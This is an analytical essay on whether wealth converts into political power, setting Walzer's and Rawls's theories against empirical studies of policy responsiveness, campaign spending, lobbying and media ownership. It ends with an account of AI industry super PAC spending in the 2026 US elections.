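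An official who takes a bribe sells what is not hers, since she makes decisions on behalf of the public. Hardly anyone defends bribery, but the sale of offices once had official approval. The French monarchy sold judgeships for centuries, and a judge who had paid for his seat had a reason to recover the price from the people who came before him. Even if every buyer had judged honestly, Walzer could object that the monarchy had chosen judges for their wealth instead of their legal ability.

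Walzer's general rule covers much more than these three bans. Suppose a developer donates to a candidate who has always favoured building. He buys no vote, decision or office, but if his views count for more than other residents' only because of his money, he has still converted money into political influence. Bribery laws can enforce the bans, but they do not cover most of the conversion that violates the rule.

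### Guarding the borders

For Walzer, political power has its own sphere, and the proper rule there is democratic. Every citizen should have a vote, but he sees nothing wrong with politicians holding much more power than others, provided that they win it by argument. Ideally, he says, the citizen who persuades the largest number "gets his way", so a good speaker will beat a bad one.

The state also guards the borders of all the other spheres. It prosecutes people who buy verdicts, and it decides whether hospitals may charge. This makes political power both the most useful and the most dangerous of the goods. *Spheres of Justice #12* (2019), a summary of the chapter on political power, lists what Walzer says officials may not do. They may not enslave anyone, control marriages or worship, corrupt the courts, or seize property arbitrarily. They may set a curriculum but not interfere with the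 actual teaching. They also may not sell their power or auction their decisions. Bribery is therefore on both of Walzer's lists, because the briber uses money to influence politics and the official uses political power to get money.

A rich person can also govern people without involving the state. Walzer's example is George Pullman, who manufactured railway carriages and built a town, which he owned, around his factory in Illinois. Dworkin's review describes Pullman as trying to own his employees' lives as he owned the machines they worked at. Walzer treats money as political power when it brings control over people as well as over goods and services. He does not want every business decision to become a public question, however. He thinks a private firm's move to new premises is normally the owner's affair, whereas moving a public office is an exercise of power over the taxpayers who fund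 it.

Walzer hoped that guarding the borders between spheres would not take a large state, because ordinary people would do much of it in their own jobs, as when an admissions tutor turns down a donor's son. Knoll finds this hard to reconcile with Walzer's statement that political power defends the boundaries of all the spheres. Knoll also complains that Walzer says what officials must not do but offers no theory of government that would stop them from invading the other spheres, or from interfering arbitrarily in people's lives even when every good is distributed justly. Knoll would take such a theory from Pettit, with a constitution that divides power and citizens who keep challenging those who hold it.

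The border between money and political power therefore matters more than the others. If a university sells an honorary degree, the damage is mostly confined to honorary degrees. But if the richest hundred in Alder control the council, they can weaken the bribery rules and let the hospital sell places in the queue. Rawls singled out the political liberties partly for a similar reason.

### When people disagree about meanings

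Walzer's rule depends on knowing what a good means to a society, and Dworkin doubted that Americans agreed on this. Walzer took public medical programmes as evidence that Americans regard medicine as a need. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that the country paid for some care for the poor but let richer people buy far more, and that this gap was also evidence of what Americans think. He accused Walzer of assuming a fixed set of spheres that a society must accept whole or not at all, so that a country that pays for hospitals must provide equal care for everyone. He asked why it couldn't guarantee the poor a minimum and leave the rest to the market.

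Campaign money raises the same difficulty. People who want limits on it say that money should not buy office, while their opponents say limits violate property rights and free speech. Walzer allowed for such disputes, writing that a just society would be "faithful to the disagreements" by giving people ways to express and settle them, and by providing alternative distributions. Dworkin found this mysterious. A country has to decide whether political action committees, which collect money for election campaigns, may operate. It cannot both allow and forbid them out of respect for the disagreement. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, likewise complains that Walzer takes too little account of social diversity and has no clear method for resolving conflicts.

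Reiner thinks these critics exaggerate how much agreement Walzer needs. Walzer called for medical care according to need in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was winning elections on promises to cut welfare spending, so he can hardly have thought that most voters already agreed with him. On Reiner's account, Americans share a commitment to avoiding pain and living a long life, and few would choose a short and glorious one, as Achilles did. Walzer infers the rule about medical care from that deeper commitment. A critic must therefore show either that Americans don't much value long life, or that they can value it and still treat medicine as a commodity.

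Dworkin had already taken the second course by suggesting a guaranteed minimum. Agreement on the value of long life does not settle how much treatment the state should provide to everyone, so Reiner's defence makes Walzer's premise more plausible but his conclusion less certain. Similarly, in politics, almost everyone agrees that citizens should govern themselves and that nobody may buy a vote, but a person can accept both and still think that a rich man may spend what he likes on advertisements. Walzer's method gives its firmest answers on vote-buying and bribery, which most countries already forbid, and its least certain ones on campaign spending.

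A society might also agree on a meaning that favours the rich. Walzer accepted that a caste system could be just where people's shared beliefs supported it. Dworkin replied that justice is "our critic not our mirror". Many nineteenth-century liberals believed that only property owners should vote. If everyone in a country believed this, wealth would be a proper qualification for power under Walzer's rule. The rich might even have helped to create the belief through the newspapers they owned. Walzer saw part of this danger, writing that the holders of a dominant good may reshape the meanings of other goods to suit it. Some critics whom Reiner discusses conclude that shared understandings probably result from domination and therefore have no moral force.

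Walzer replies that meanings are never finally settled. Every tradition contains arguments, and a social critic can point out where a society falls short of its own principles. An opponent of a property-based vote could have asked why a country that called itself free let a tenth of its men rule the rest. But she would have needed a newspaper willing to print her question. Walzer's reply is therefore least useful where the wealthy have already bought most of the means of reaching the public.

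### What is wrong with the sale?

Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods, and that he should not classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. Suppose an official grants a building permit in return for a job for her nephew. She has done the same wrong as if she had taken cash. An applicant who pays the official permit fee, however, does nothing wrong. The difference lies in why the official granted the permit. Walzer's general rule can accommodate both cases, because it forbids the improper use of *any* good to obtain another. The objection is stronger against his list of things that money cannot buy.

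Judith Andre, another philosopher, sorts the items on the list into different kinds. Friendship does not need a law to protect it from sale, because a person who is paid to be friendly is not thereby a friend. The law does have to forbid the sale of votes, because people can sell them and often have. Selling a slave is wrong because nobody should own a person, and giving the slave away would be no better. A citizen, by contrast, has every right to a vote but no right to pass it on. The price is not the main problem with selling a vote, since a man who let his employer cast his vote as a favour would weaken everybody else's say just as much as if he had charged $50.

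Other philosophers explain the ban on selling votes without relying on shared meanings. Satz, in *Noxious Markets*, would block some markets because they prevent people from dealing with each other as equal citizens. *Vote markets democracy and relational egalitarianism* sets out a "plutocracy objection": the rich can better afford to buy votes and the poor have more reason to sell them, so a legal market would make opportunities for political influence less equal. These reasons would still apply in a country where people saw nothing improper in selling a vote. They also apply more easily to campaign spending, about which people disagree, because they depend on how the spending affects other citizens. The plutocracy objection is closer to Rawls than to Walzer, since it appeals to equal opportunities for influence.

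### Do separate inequalities add up to equality?

Arneson doubts that blocking every exchange on Walzer's list would produce anything that deserves to be called equality. The definition of complex equality allows the same people to come top in every sphere, as long as they do so for the proper reason in each, and it doesn't limit how far ahead of everyone else they may be.

Suppose the ten thousand adults of the town of Birch compete in five spheres: money, politics, education, public honour and love. If success in one sphere is unrelated to success in the others, a person has a one in 100,000 chance of being in the top tenth in all five, so Birch probably has no such person, though about 310 people will be in the bottom half in all five. If the same qualities bring success everywhere, the same thousand people will be in the top tenth in every sphere. Birch could satisfy Walzer's rule in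 either case.

Walzer expected success in different spheres to go largely to different people. People have many different talents, such as mechanical skill, endurance, memory and sensitivity, and they want many different things, from political power to sailboats and baseball teams. He called it a "democratic wager" that these talents are not all concentrated in the same people. If the same people did win everywhere, he wrote in *Spheres of Justice*, this would show that a society of equals "was not a lively possibility". Arneson argues that "a society of equals" must here mean one in which people have roughly equal shares of good things overall, which is the ordinary idea of equality that Walzer claimed to have replaced. Complex equality would then be at best a way of achieving ordinary equality, and it would work only if the wager proved correct.

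The political philosopher David Miller gives a better account of Walzer's aim. On his reading, which Knoll reports, the equality lies in how people relate to one another. When different people succeed in different spheres, nobody wins in all of them, and everyone can have the same status as a citizen. A mayor who loses to her plumber at chess and waits behind him at the clinic finds it harder to look down on him. Walzer made a similar argument in his 1995 reply to Arneson, writing that complex equality is still a kind of equality because "the adjective qualifies the noun, it doesn't replace it". Under it, people would be more equal than now by at least one measure, since some people would dominate others far less.

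This reply makes the theory depend on a claim about domination, which Arneson also disputes. He says that one person dominates another when he has a great deal of control over her life, she lacks similar control over his, and he uses his control in ways she has good reason to find galling or degrading. A husband can do this within a marriage, and a boss within a factory, without converting an advantage in one sphere into an advantage in another. Where people accept such authority as part of what a marriage or a job means, a society can respect all its social meanings and still be full of domination. Separating the spheres only prevents the boss's power from extending outside the factory. Arneson adds that inequality can be troubling without domination, as between the richest people in rich countries and the poorest people in distant poor ones, who never deal with each other.

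Arneson's criticisms weaken complex equality as a full theory of justice more than they weaken Walzer's objection to conversion. If the same thousand people in Birch came top in everything on their merits, it would still be wrong for one of them to buy a council seat. But the criticisms also weaken Walzer's case for leaving large fortunes alone. A rich person who has also come top in every other sphere, and so has the best education, many admirers and well-placed friends, can more easily turn money into power without an obvious purchase. Walzer admitted that people can convert goods in "subtle and indirect" ways that follow lines of class and race.

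### A rich candidate

Suppose a hotel owner runs for governor and spends $50 million of her own money. Her opponent, a schoolteacher with the same political talent and drive, can raise $2 million. The hotel owner bribes nobody, and she owes no favours because she takes no donations. Most voters see her advertisements many times and hardly hear of the teacher, and she wins the election.

None of the bans on Walzer's list clearly applies, because nobody sold her a vote or the office. She bought airtime, which a hotel may also buy. His general rule applies only if she won merely because of her money, and her supporters will say that voters liked her arguments. The teacher can reply that voters never got the chance to compare arguments. To decide between these answers, Walzer has to say whether election airtime is an ordinary commodity or part of the sphere of politics. He would probably say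 politics, because he thinks power should go to the most persuasive citizen. But Dworkin thought that Americans have no shared understanding on this kind of question.

Rawls can avoid that question by asking whether two people with similar gifts and motivation had roughly equal chances, whatever their wealth. If the hotel owner had an 80 per cent chance of winning and the teacher 20 per cent, and the owner's money explains the difference, the society has failed to secure the fair value of the political liberties. Rawls would reach the same conclusion if she had lost, or if every voter thought her spending was proper. But somebody has to estimate those chances, which is a difficulty for Rawls.

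If a film star with little money ran instead and won purely on his fame, Walzer could object that celebrity had invaded politics. Rawls's guarantee would not obviously apply, because it compares people from different classes. If the hotel owner won and steered tourism grants to her own hotels, Walzer would condemn that under the same rule as her purchase of influence. Rawls's guarantee of the fair value of the political liberties deals directly only with how she got into office and how much influence other citizens have. Either philosopher could support a public grant that let the teacher match her spending. If the grant failed to make their chances roughly equal, Rawls would have a reason to reduce fortunes like hers, while Walzer would first look for a better way to keep the money out of the election.

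## Does money in fact buy votes, laws and opinion?

Rawls and Walzer both assumed that wealth will turn into political power unless something stops it. Political scientists have tried to measure how far it does, but the claim that money rules politics can mean that the rich get what they want, that they get it because they pay, or that they could get it even if everyone else united against them. Suppose the quarry owner in Alder gets his permit. The councillors may have liked quarries all along, in which case his donations made no difference. Even if the donations won him the permit, he might have lost if the whole town had objected.

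### Whose preferences become law?

The best-known evidence that the rich get what they want comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the US federal government adopted each one within four years. He estimated support for each proposal at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. When he and Page put the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model, those of middle-income people had almost no effect on adoption. A proposal had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans supported it, and a 45 per cent chance when four in five did.

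The influence of the rich and the middle-income group is hard to separate because they mostly want the same things. The correlation between their levels of support for proposals is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, therefore looked only at the 185 proposals, about a tenth of those in Gilens's data, on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. The rich got their way on 98 and the middle-income group on 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

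Comparing this result with an even split slightly understates the advantage of the rich, because most proposals fail in the United States whoever supports them, and in these disagreements the rich were more often the ones who wanted change (107 cases against 78). If the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same share of each kind of proposal, the rich would have won about 87 times instead of 98. Branham and colleagues report that the government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals that the rich favoured and the middle opposed, but only 26 per cent of those that the middle favoured and the rich opposed. The rich still lost often, and their victories over the middle were not all conservative, since one was wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

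The middle class and the rich agree so often that the middle class can get most of what it wants even from a government that responds only to the rich. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, offered this "coincidental representation" as a reason why middle-income voters had not rebelled. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, objected that such a coincidence is no substitute for influence. Rawls would have to side with Gilens, since the fair value of political liberties concerns influence rather than results, though a voter who cares only about getting good schools might side with Enns.

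Gilens also drew on earlier work that avoided some of the overlap by looking only at proposals on which support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Among these, support from the affluent made a large difference to whether a proposal passed, while support from the poor made none. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that selecting proposals this way can produce the result by itself. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined. The invented figures below show how.

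| Proposals | 30% of the poor in favour | 60% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rich like them more than the poor do | 32 of 80 pass (40%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
| Poor like them more than the rich do | 4 of 20 pass (20%) | 24 of 80 pass (30%) |
| All proposals | 36 of 100 pass (36%) | 34 of 100 pass (34%) |

For each kind of proposal, doubling support among the poor adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing. But proposals that the rich like more pass more often, and most of them have little support among the poor. A researcher who looks only at the bottom row would conclude that support from the poor has no effect.

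Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, and applied Gilens's method to them. The method typically estimated the influence of the affluent at 0.49 and that of the poor at −0.01. Gilens's estimates from the real data were similar, at 0.46 and 0.02. The method also implies that American policy ignored women, Democrats and independents, which is hard to believe.

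Enns also tried a corrected method on artificial data in which only the affluent had influence. The poor still appeared to have influence, because their preferences were so similar to those of the affluent. Gilens's data are therefore compatible with the poor having equal influence or none, and Enns does not conclude that their influence is equal.

Even after the correction, a proposal with a given level of support was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. Enns built this difference into his artificial data because it exists in the real data, and he suggests that it may come from organised business, the very rich or politicians' own opinions. He doubts that it always benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. A better chance of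 that cut passing would hardly please the 83 per cent or so of affluent people who did not support it. His doubt is less convincing for popular proposals. For example, 81 per cent of the affluent and 52 per cent of the poor supported ending the extra income tax that some married couples paid.

The "affluent" in all this work are also not very rich. Enns puts the 90th percentile of family income at just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. The studies that made Americans ask whether they lived in an oligarchy were therefore comparing families like this with slightly poorer ones. Enns thinks the superrich probably do have undue influence, but ordinary surveys provide almost no evidence of what they want.

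The pattern in Europe is similar. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, used surveys of about two million people in thirty countries between 1978 and 2017, and checked whether governments had carried out about 3,000 proposals five years after each survey. On average, the outcome matched the wishes of 57.1 per cent of people in the richest fifth, 55.1 per cent of those in the middle and 53.7 per cent of those in the poorest fifth. The gap is small but appears in almost every country and year. But when Persson and Sundell instead counted how often the outcome matched what the majority of each group wanted, the middle did best, at 51 per cent, followed by the rich at 48 and the poor at 40.

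The choice of statistical model affects the results even more. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that, overall, policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely. The gap was much wider in models that included several income groups at once than in models that took each group separately. Models with several groups are in principle better suited to estimating who has influence, but their results are also more easily distorted when the groups' preferences are closely matched. On the available evidence, the poor get their way less often than the rich, and the difference between the rich and the middle is small and uncertain.

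### Do they get it because they pay?

Donations do not appear to be the main reason for this advantage. If they were, it should be greatest in the United States, where campaigns rely heavily on private money, and on economic policy, which the rich care about most. Elkjær and Klitgaard found that the advantage was smaller in American studies than in studies of other rich democracies, and that it did not vary significantly between areas of policy. They suspect a cause that operates in much the same way everywhere, such as richer people voting more and knowing more about politics.

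Persson and Sundell likewise found no link between the size of the gap and a country's economic inequality, turnout, union membership or rules on campaign finance. But they measured those rules only by how far a country required campaigns to disclose donations. A country could score well while allowing donations of any size, so the result is weak evidence about limits on donations or spending.

Political parties may also explain part of the advantage. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. Senators follow the voters of their own party, and Republican voters are richer on average. When Republicans are in power, policy therefore tends to match what richer people want, even if senators pay no attention to income. Persson and Sundell mention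 another possible explanation, that well-off people are overrepresented in parliaments and may vote for what the rich want because they want it themselves.

All these studies compare opinions with outcomes, and none observes a payment. Researchers who do look at payments cannot infer from a friendly vote that the money worked, because donors tend to back politicians who already agree with them. Comparing politicians who took money with those who didn't can also understate its effect. If an oil company gives only to waverers and wins half of them over, the senators who took its money will still look less friendly to oil than the loyal supporters who received nothing. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* argues that the wealthy's share of American donations has risen almost fivefold and that this has changed political outcomes. Politicians who receive more from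 wealthy donors vote more in line with those donors' interests, but the same pattern would appear if the donors were giving to politicians who already agreed with them.

An experiment can avoid this problem. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports one that Kalla and Broockman ran in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from the same party, asking each to meet about a dozen local supporters of the bill who had given money to political campaigns. The email described the supporters as "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" in the rest. The requests were otherwise identical.

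About half of the offices agreed to a meeting, whether the email called the people attending donors or constituents. But the supposed donors were more likely to meet senior staff or the member of Congress. They met a senior official of any kind in 18.8 per cent of the offices emailed, compared with 5.5 per cent for constituents. They met the member or the chief of staff in 12.5 per cent (8 of 64), compared with 2.4 per cent (3 of 127). These last counts are small, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments.

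The email did not say that the visitors had given money to the politician who received it. Kalla and Broockman reason that if a vague mention of donations can have this effect, a large cheque handed over in person probably has at least as much. The visitors were not necessarily rich, and the experiment does not show what they achieved in the meetings. Only nine members of Congress signed up to support the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and it never came to a vote.

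In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez report a second experiment, in which they sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states. They found no evidence that officials treated political donors better. The two results are compatible, since officials have a legal duty to answer such requests and many of those who answer them never stand for election. A chief of staff can choose whom to meet, and works for a politician who has to pay for another campaign.

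Lobbyists' earnings also suggest that access is worth paying for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy presumably hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

### If policy is for sale, why is it so cheap?

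Kalla and Broockman put spending on the 2012 congressional elections at $3.7 billion. The federal government spent about $7 trillion over the same two-year election cycle, so the campaigns cost about 5 cents for every $100 of federal spending. If donors could buy a share of that money so cheaply, more of them should have bid up the price. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder pointed out that most campaign money came from individuals, usually in modest amounts. They argued that people give to politicians much as they give to charities or football clubs, because they enjoy taking part. On this view, the money is not an investment, so it is unsurprising that it earns no return. They also reviewed the research on campaign finance. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary of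 that review, more than three-quarters of the research was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way from what people expect.

Other explanations for why political spending is so low are less reassuring. Bribery is a crime, so a donor cannot sue a senator who takes the money and then votes against the donor's wishes, and few people pay much for a promise they cannot enforce. Spending may also be low because the threat of it is enough. A developer who could easily spend a million dollars against a councillor may never need to. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only the money donors actually spend to a police force that concludes guns play little part in robbery because robbers seldom fire them.

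A small effect can also be worth a lot of money. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined all the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008 and the lobbying by energy firms. She estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very slightly but earned firms an average return of more than 130 per cent. If a clause is worth $1 billion to a company, for example, raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million. Spending $400,000 on a lobbyist who can do that is worthwhile, even though the clause will probably fail. In the terms used here, the company has bought a little influence but nothing close to control. Kang's figures depend on a model of how firms decide what to spend, so they are less certain than experimental results.

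The puzzle therefore counts against the idea that donors can simply buy the laws they want, though it does not show that they get nothing for their money. It also leaves out political spending that never appears in campaign accounts, such as the purchase of a newspaper.

### Can money win an election?

Candidates who spend more usually win, but this may be because donors like to back likely winners. To address this problem, Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared repeat US House races between the same two candidates. Their talents and their district stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that extra spending by either candidate changed very few votes.

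Later experiments had similar results, at least for prominent contests. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on doorstep visits, phone calls, letters and advertisements. Its best estimate of their average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before the vote, but the effect faded. They were more persuasive in primaries and referendums, where voters cannot rely on a party label.

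Television advertising seems to have a little more effect. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied contests from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers saw different numbers of advertisements. Advertising won votes at every level, but far more in races for offices such as state treasurer than in presidential races. Donors therefore probably have a better chance of changing the result of an election that few people are following.

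This research does not show that a candidate can do without money. An experiment typically compares voters who hear from a well-funded campaign with voters who hear slightly less from the same campaign. The hotel owner who spent $50 million on her race for governor might have done just as well with $40 million, but her opponent, the schoolteacher, might have done much better with $10 million than with $2 million. The studies mostly measure the effect of extra spending like the hotel owner's last $10 million, whereas Rawls's question about fair chances depends more on the effect of the money the schoolteacher lacked.

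Money may also have much of its effect before the campaign begins, by influencing who runs. Motolinia, Klašnja and Weschle (2025), in *The Super Rich and the Rest*, find that when politicians face more pressure to finance campaigns, legislatures contain a larger share of wealthy members, and that the very wealthy gain most. This supports Christiano's description of money as a gatekeeper.

### What happens when somebody buys the news?

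The owner of a television station can change what viewers see at any time, not only around elections. In 2017 Sinclair, an American broadcasting company with a conservative reputation, bought a group of local stations. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, compared the news on these stations before and after the sale with the news on rival stations in the same places. After the sale, the stations carried more national politics and less local politics, their coverage moved to the right, and they lost a few viewers.

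The loss of viewers and the comparison with rivals make it unlikely that Sinclair was simply giving local audiences what they wanted. But this does not necessarily mean that Sinclair sacrificed profit for politics. Running one national report on many stations is cheaper than producing a separate local report for each, so the company could have lost some viewers and still made more money. The study shows that a change of owner can change the news, but not that the owner wanted power.

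Levendusky (2022), in *How Does Local TV News Change Viewers' Attitudes?*, found that people living in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate. Sinclair chose where to buy stations, so these areas may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The arrival of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that Rupert Murdoch's company launched in 1996, is a better test of the effect on votes, though it does not test a change of owner. By 2000, cable companies had added Fox in about a fifth of American towns, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local politics. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared election results in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where Fox was available. A gain of that size would not matter in most elections,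 but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

Fox provides some of the best evidence that a rich owner's money can change how people vote. The case hardly fits the usual picture of someone paying for influence, because Fox became very profitable. An owner in that position gains political influence while getting richer, so researchers won't find a payment for that influence in the campaign accounts.

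Control of the news also complicates the research on whose preferences become law, because those studies take people's opinions as given. In *Political inequality isn't responsible for economic inequality*, an interview with Grossmann (2026), the political scientist Andrew Taylor reports that poor Americans do not make redistribution a priority and would rather their representatives helped constituents and brought money to the district. If so, a Congress that does little about inequality may be representing them quite well. Walzer would ask whether the rich helped shape those priorities. The Sinclair and Fox studies show that owners can shift opinion somewhat, but they do not come close to showing that owners created the poor's lack of interest in redistribution, which may have many other sources, including distrust of the government that would carry it out.

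### Could the rich win against everyone else?

In Branham and colleagues' data, a majority of the rich favoured 91 proposals that majorities of middle-income and poor people opposed. Of these, 35 (38 per cent) became policy, almost the same as the 40 per cent rate for proposals that all three groups favoured. Proposals favoured by the middle and the poor but not by the rich succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, slightly less often than proposals that no group's majority favoured.

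Those numbers do not show that the rich can overrule the rest of the country, because the middle got the same share when it stood alone. It was the only group in favour of 24 proposals and got 9 of them, also 38 per cent. Nor was the majority against a proposal a united opposition. When the rich and the middle took opposite sides, their levels of support differed by only about 11 percentage points on average, and many of the people who told a pollster that they opposed a policy would never have telephoned a senator about it.

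Public opinion seems to affect policy even when business takes a position. Enns used Gilens's data to compare the general public with organised interests and found that public support was a strong predictor of whether a proposal passed, at least as strong as the positions of business groups. Those positions predicted outcomes much better than the positions of unions and other mass-membership groups did. Business is therefore unlikely to override public opinion routinely on the issues pollsters ask about, though it may do so in particular cases.

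A fortune cannot always buy high office. Meg Whitman, a former chief executive of eBay, spent about $144 million of her own money running for governor of California in 2010 and lost by 13 points to Jerry Brown. Brown spent far less, but he had already been governor and had the support of the trade unions. A less familiar opponent without that support might have done worse against her.

All of this evidence concerns contests that people noticed. Pollsters ask about Medicare and the defence budget, but rarely about the definition of a taxable asset on page 600 of a finance bill. A company that persuades a legislator to change such a definition may face no opposition, because hardly anyone else knows the change is being considered.

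## What has money from the AI industry bought in politics so far?

The AI industry's first large venture into US elections came in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The count comes from White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and covers official filings up to election day, 3 November. It leaves out donations from Elon Musk, which Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, puts at more than $400 million. Musk owns an AI company, but most of his fortune came from cars and rockets.

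### Two rival networks

Fortune (2025) reported in August that technology investors and executives were putting $100 million into a network called Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million that year. The network supports light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

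Its founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, as White notes in the newsletter Citation Needed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to friends in both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic stipulated that the group could not spend the gift on elections, but with $20 million for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive,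 Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that the rules Anthropic supports would help its own business.

The amount each side has raised is unclear. Leading the Future told reporters that it had $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but by July its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group claimed more than $80 million by the end of June, while the super PACs in its network had reported $9.2 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may be in the networks' nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors.

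### The New York primary

Both networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, about a third of its spending by July, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

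Published totals for the New York race differ by a factor of ten because they cover different dates and different spenders. The smallest comes from *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed in May, before much of the advertising ran. The largest, about $27 million, comes from White's figures for all the AI and cryptocurrency groups she tracks. By her count, they spent $105.6 million on three races, and subtracting the sums for Ohio and Nebraska leaves the New York total.

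| Source | Date of count | Money included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | May | Leading the Future's ads against Bores | over $2.4 million |
| CNBC | July | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | about $8 million |
| Sledge | October | Both networks, for and against Bores | $21.3 million |
| Stan | November | Both networks, for and against Bores | about $23 million |
| White | November | All AI and cryptocurrency groups | about $27 million |

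Sledge's and Stan's figures differ by almost $2 million, although they seem to count the same thing. Stan's round figure for Public First may be too high or include money from allied groups. By July, Citation Needed had found only $15.6 million in total support from the network for Bores and the other Democrats it backed.

The primary also makes the industry's national spending look more favorable to Democrats than it was. White finds that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats, but more than $20 million of that went on a contest between Democrats, where an attack on Bores counts as help for his rivals.

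Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but Bores, the candidate it backed, still lost. The money may have helped him, since he might have done worse without it, and his loss does not show that Leading the Future's attacks beat him. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat, and inferred that the group knew it was not responsible. If the attacks did decide the race, they defeated one energetic legislator and gave others a reason to be careful, but they did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat.

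### Safe seats and South Carolina

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then nearly stopped spending. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly on candidates who were almost certain to win. Its only involvement in a competitive race was its support for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings.

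Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because it was published a day earlier. On the night Graham lost, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Sledge's interviewees think the networks retreated because they underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. In one poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate whom an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, paid for the poll, and people often overstate how much one fact would change their vote. But the networks also seem to have worried that AI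 would put voters off, since Curi reports that their advertisements largely avoided the subject.

Stan reports that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman was well placed to know because OpenAI's president was one of the main donors, but he also had a reason to downplay the money once it had become unpopular.

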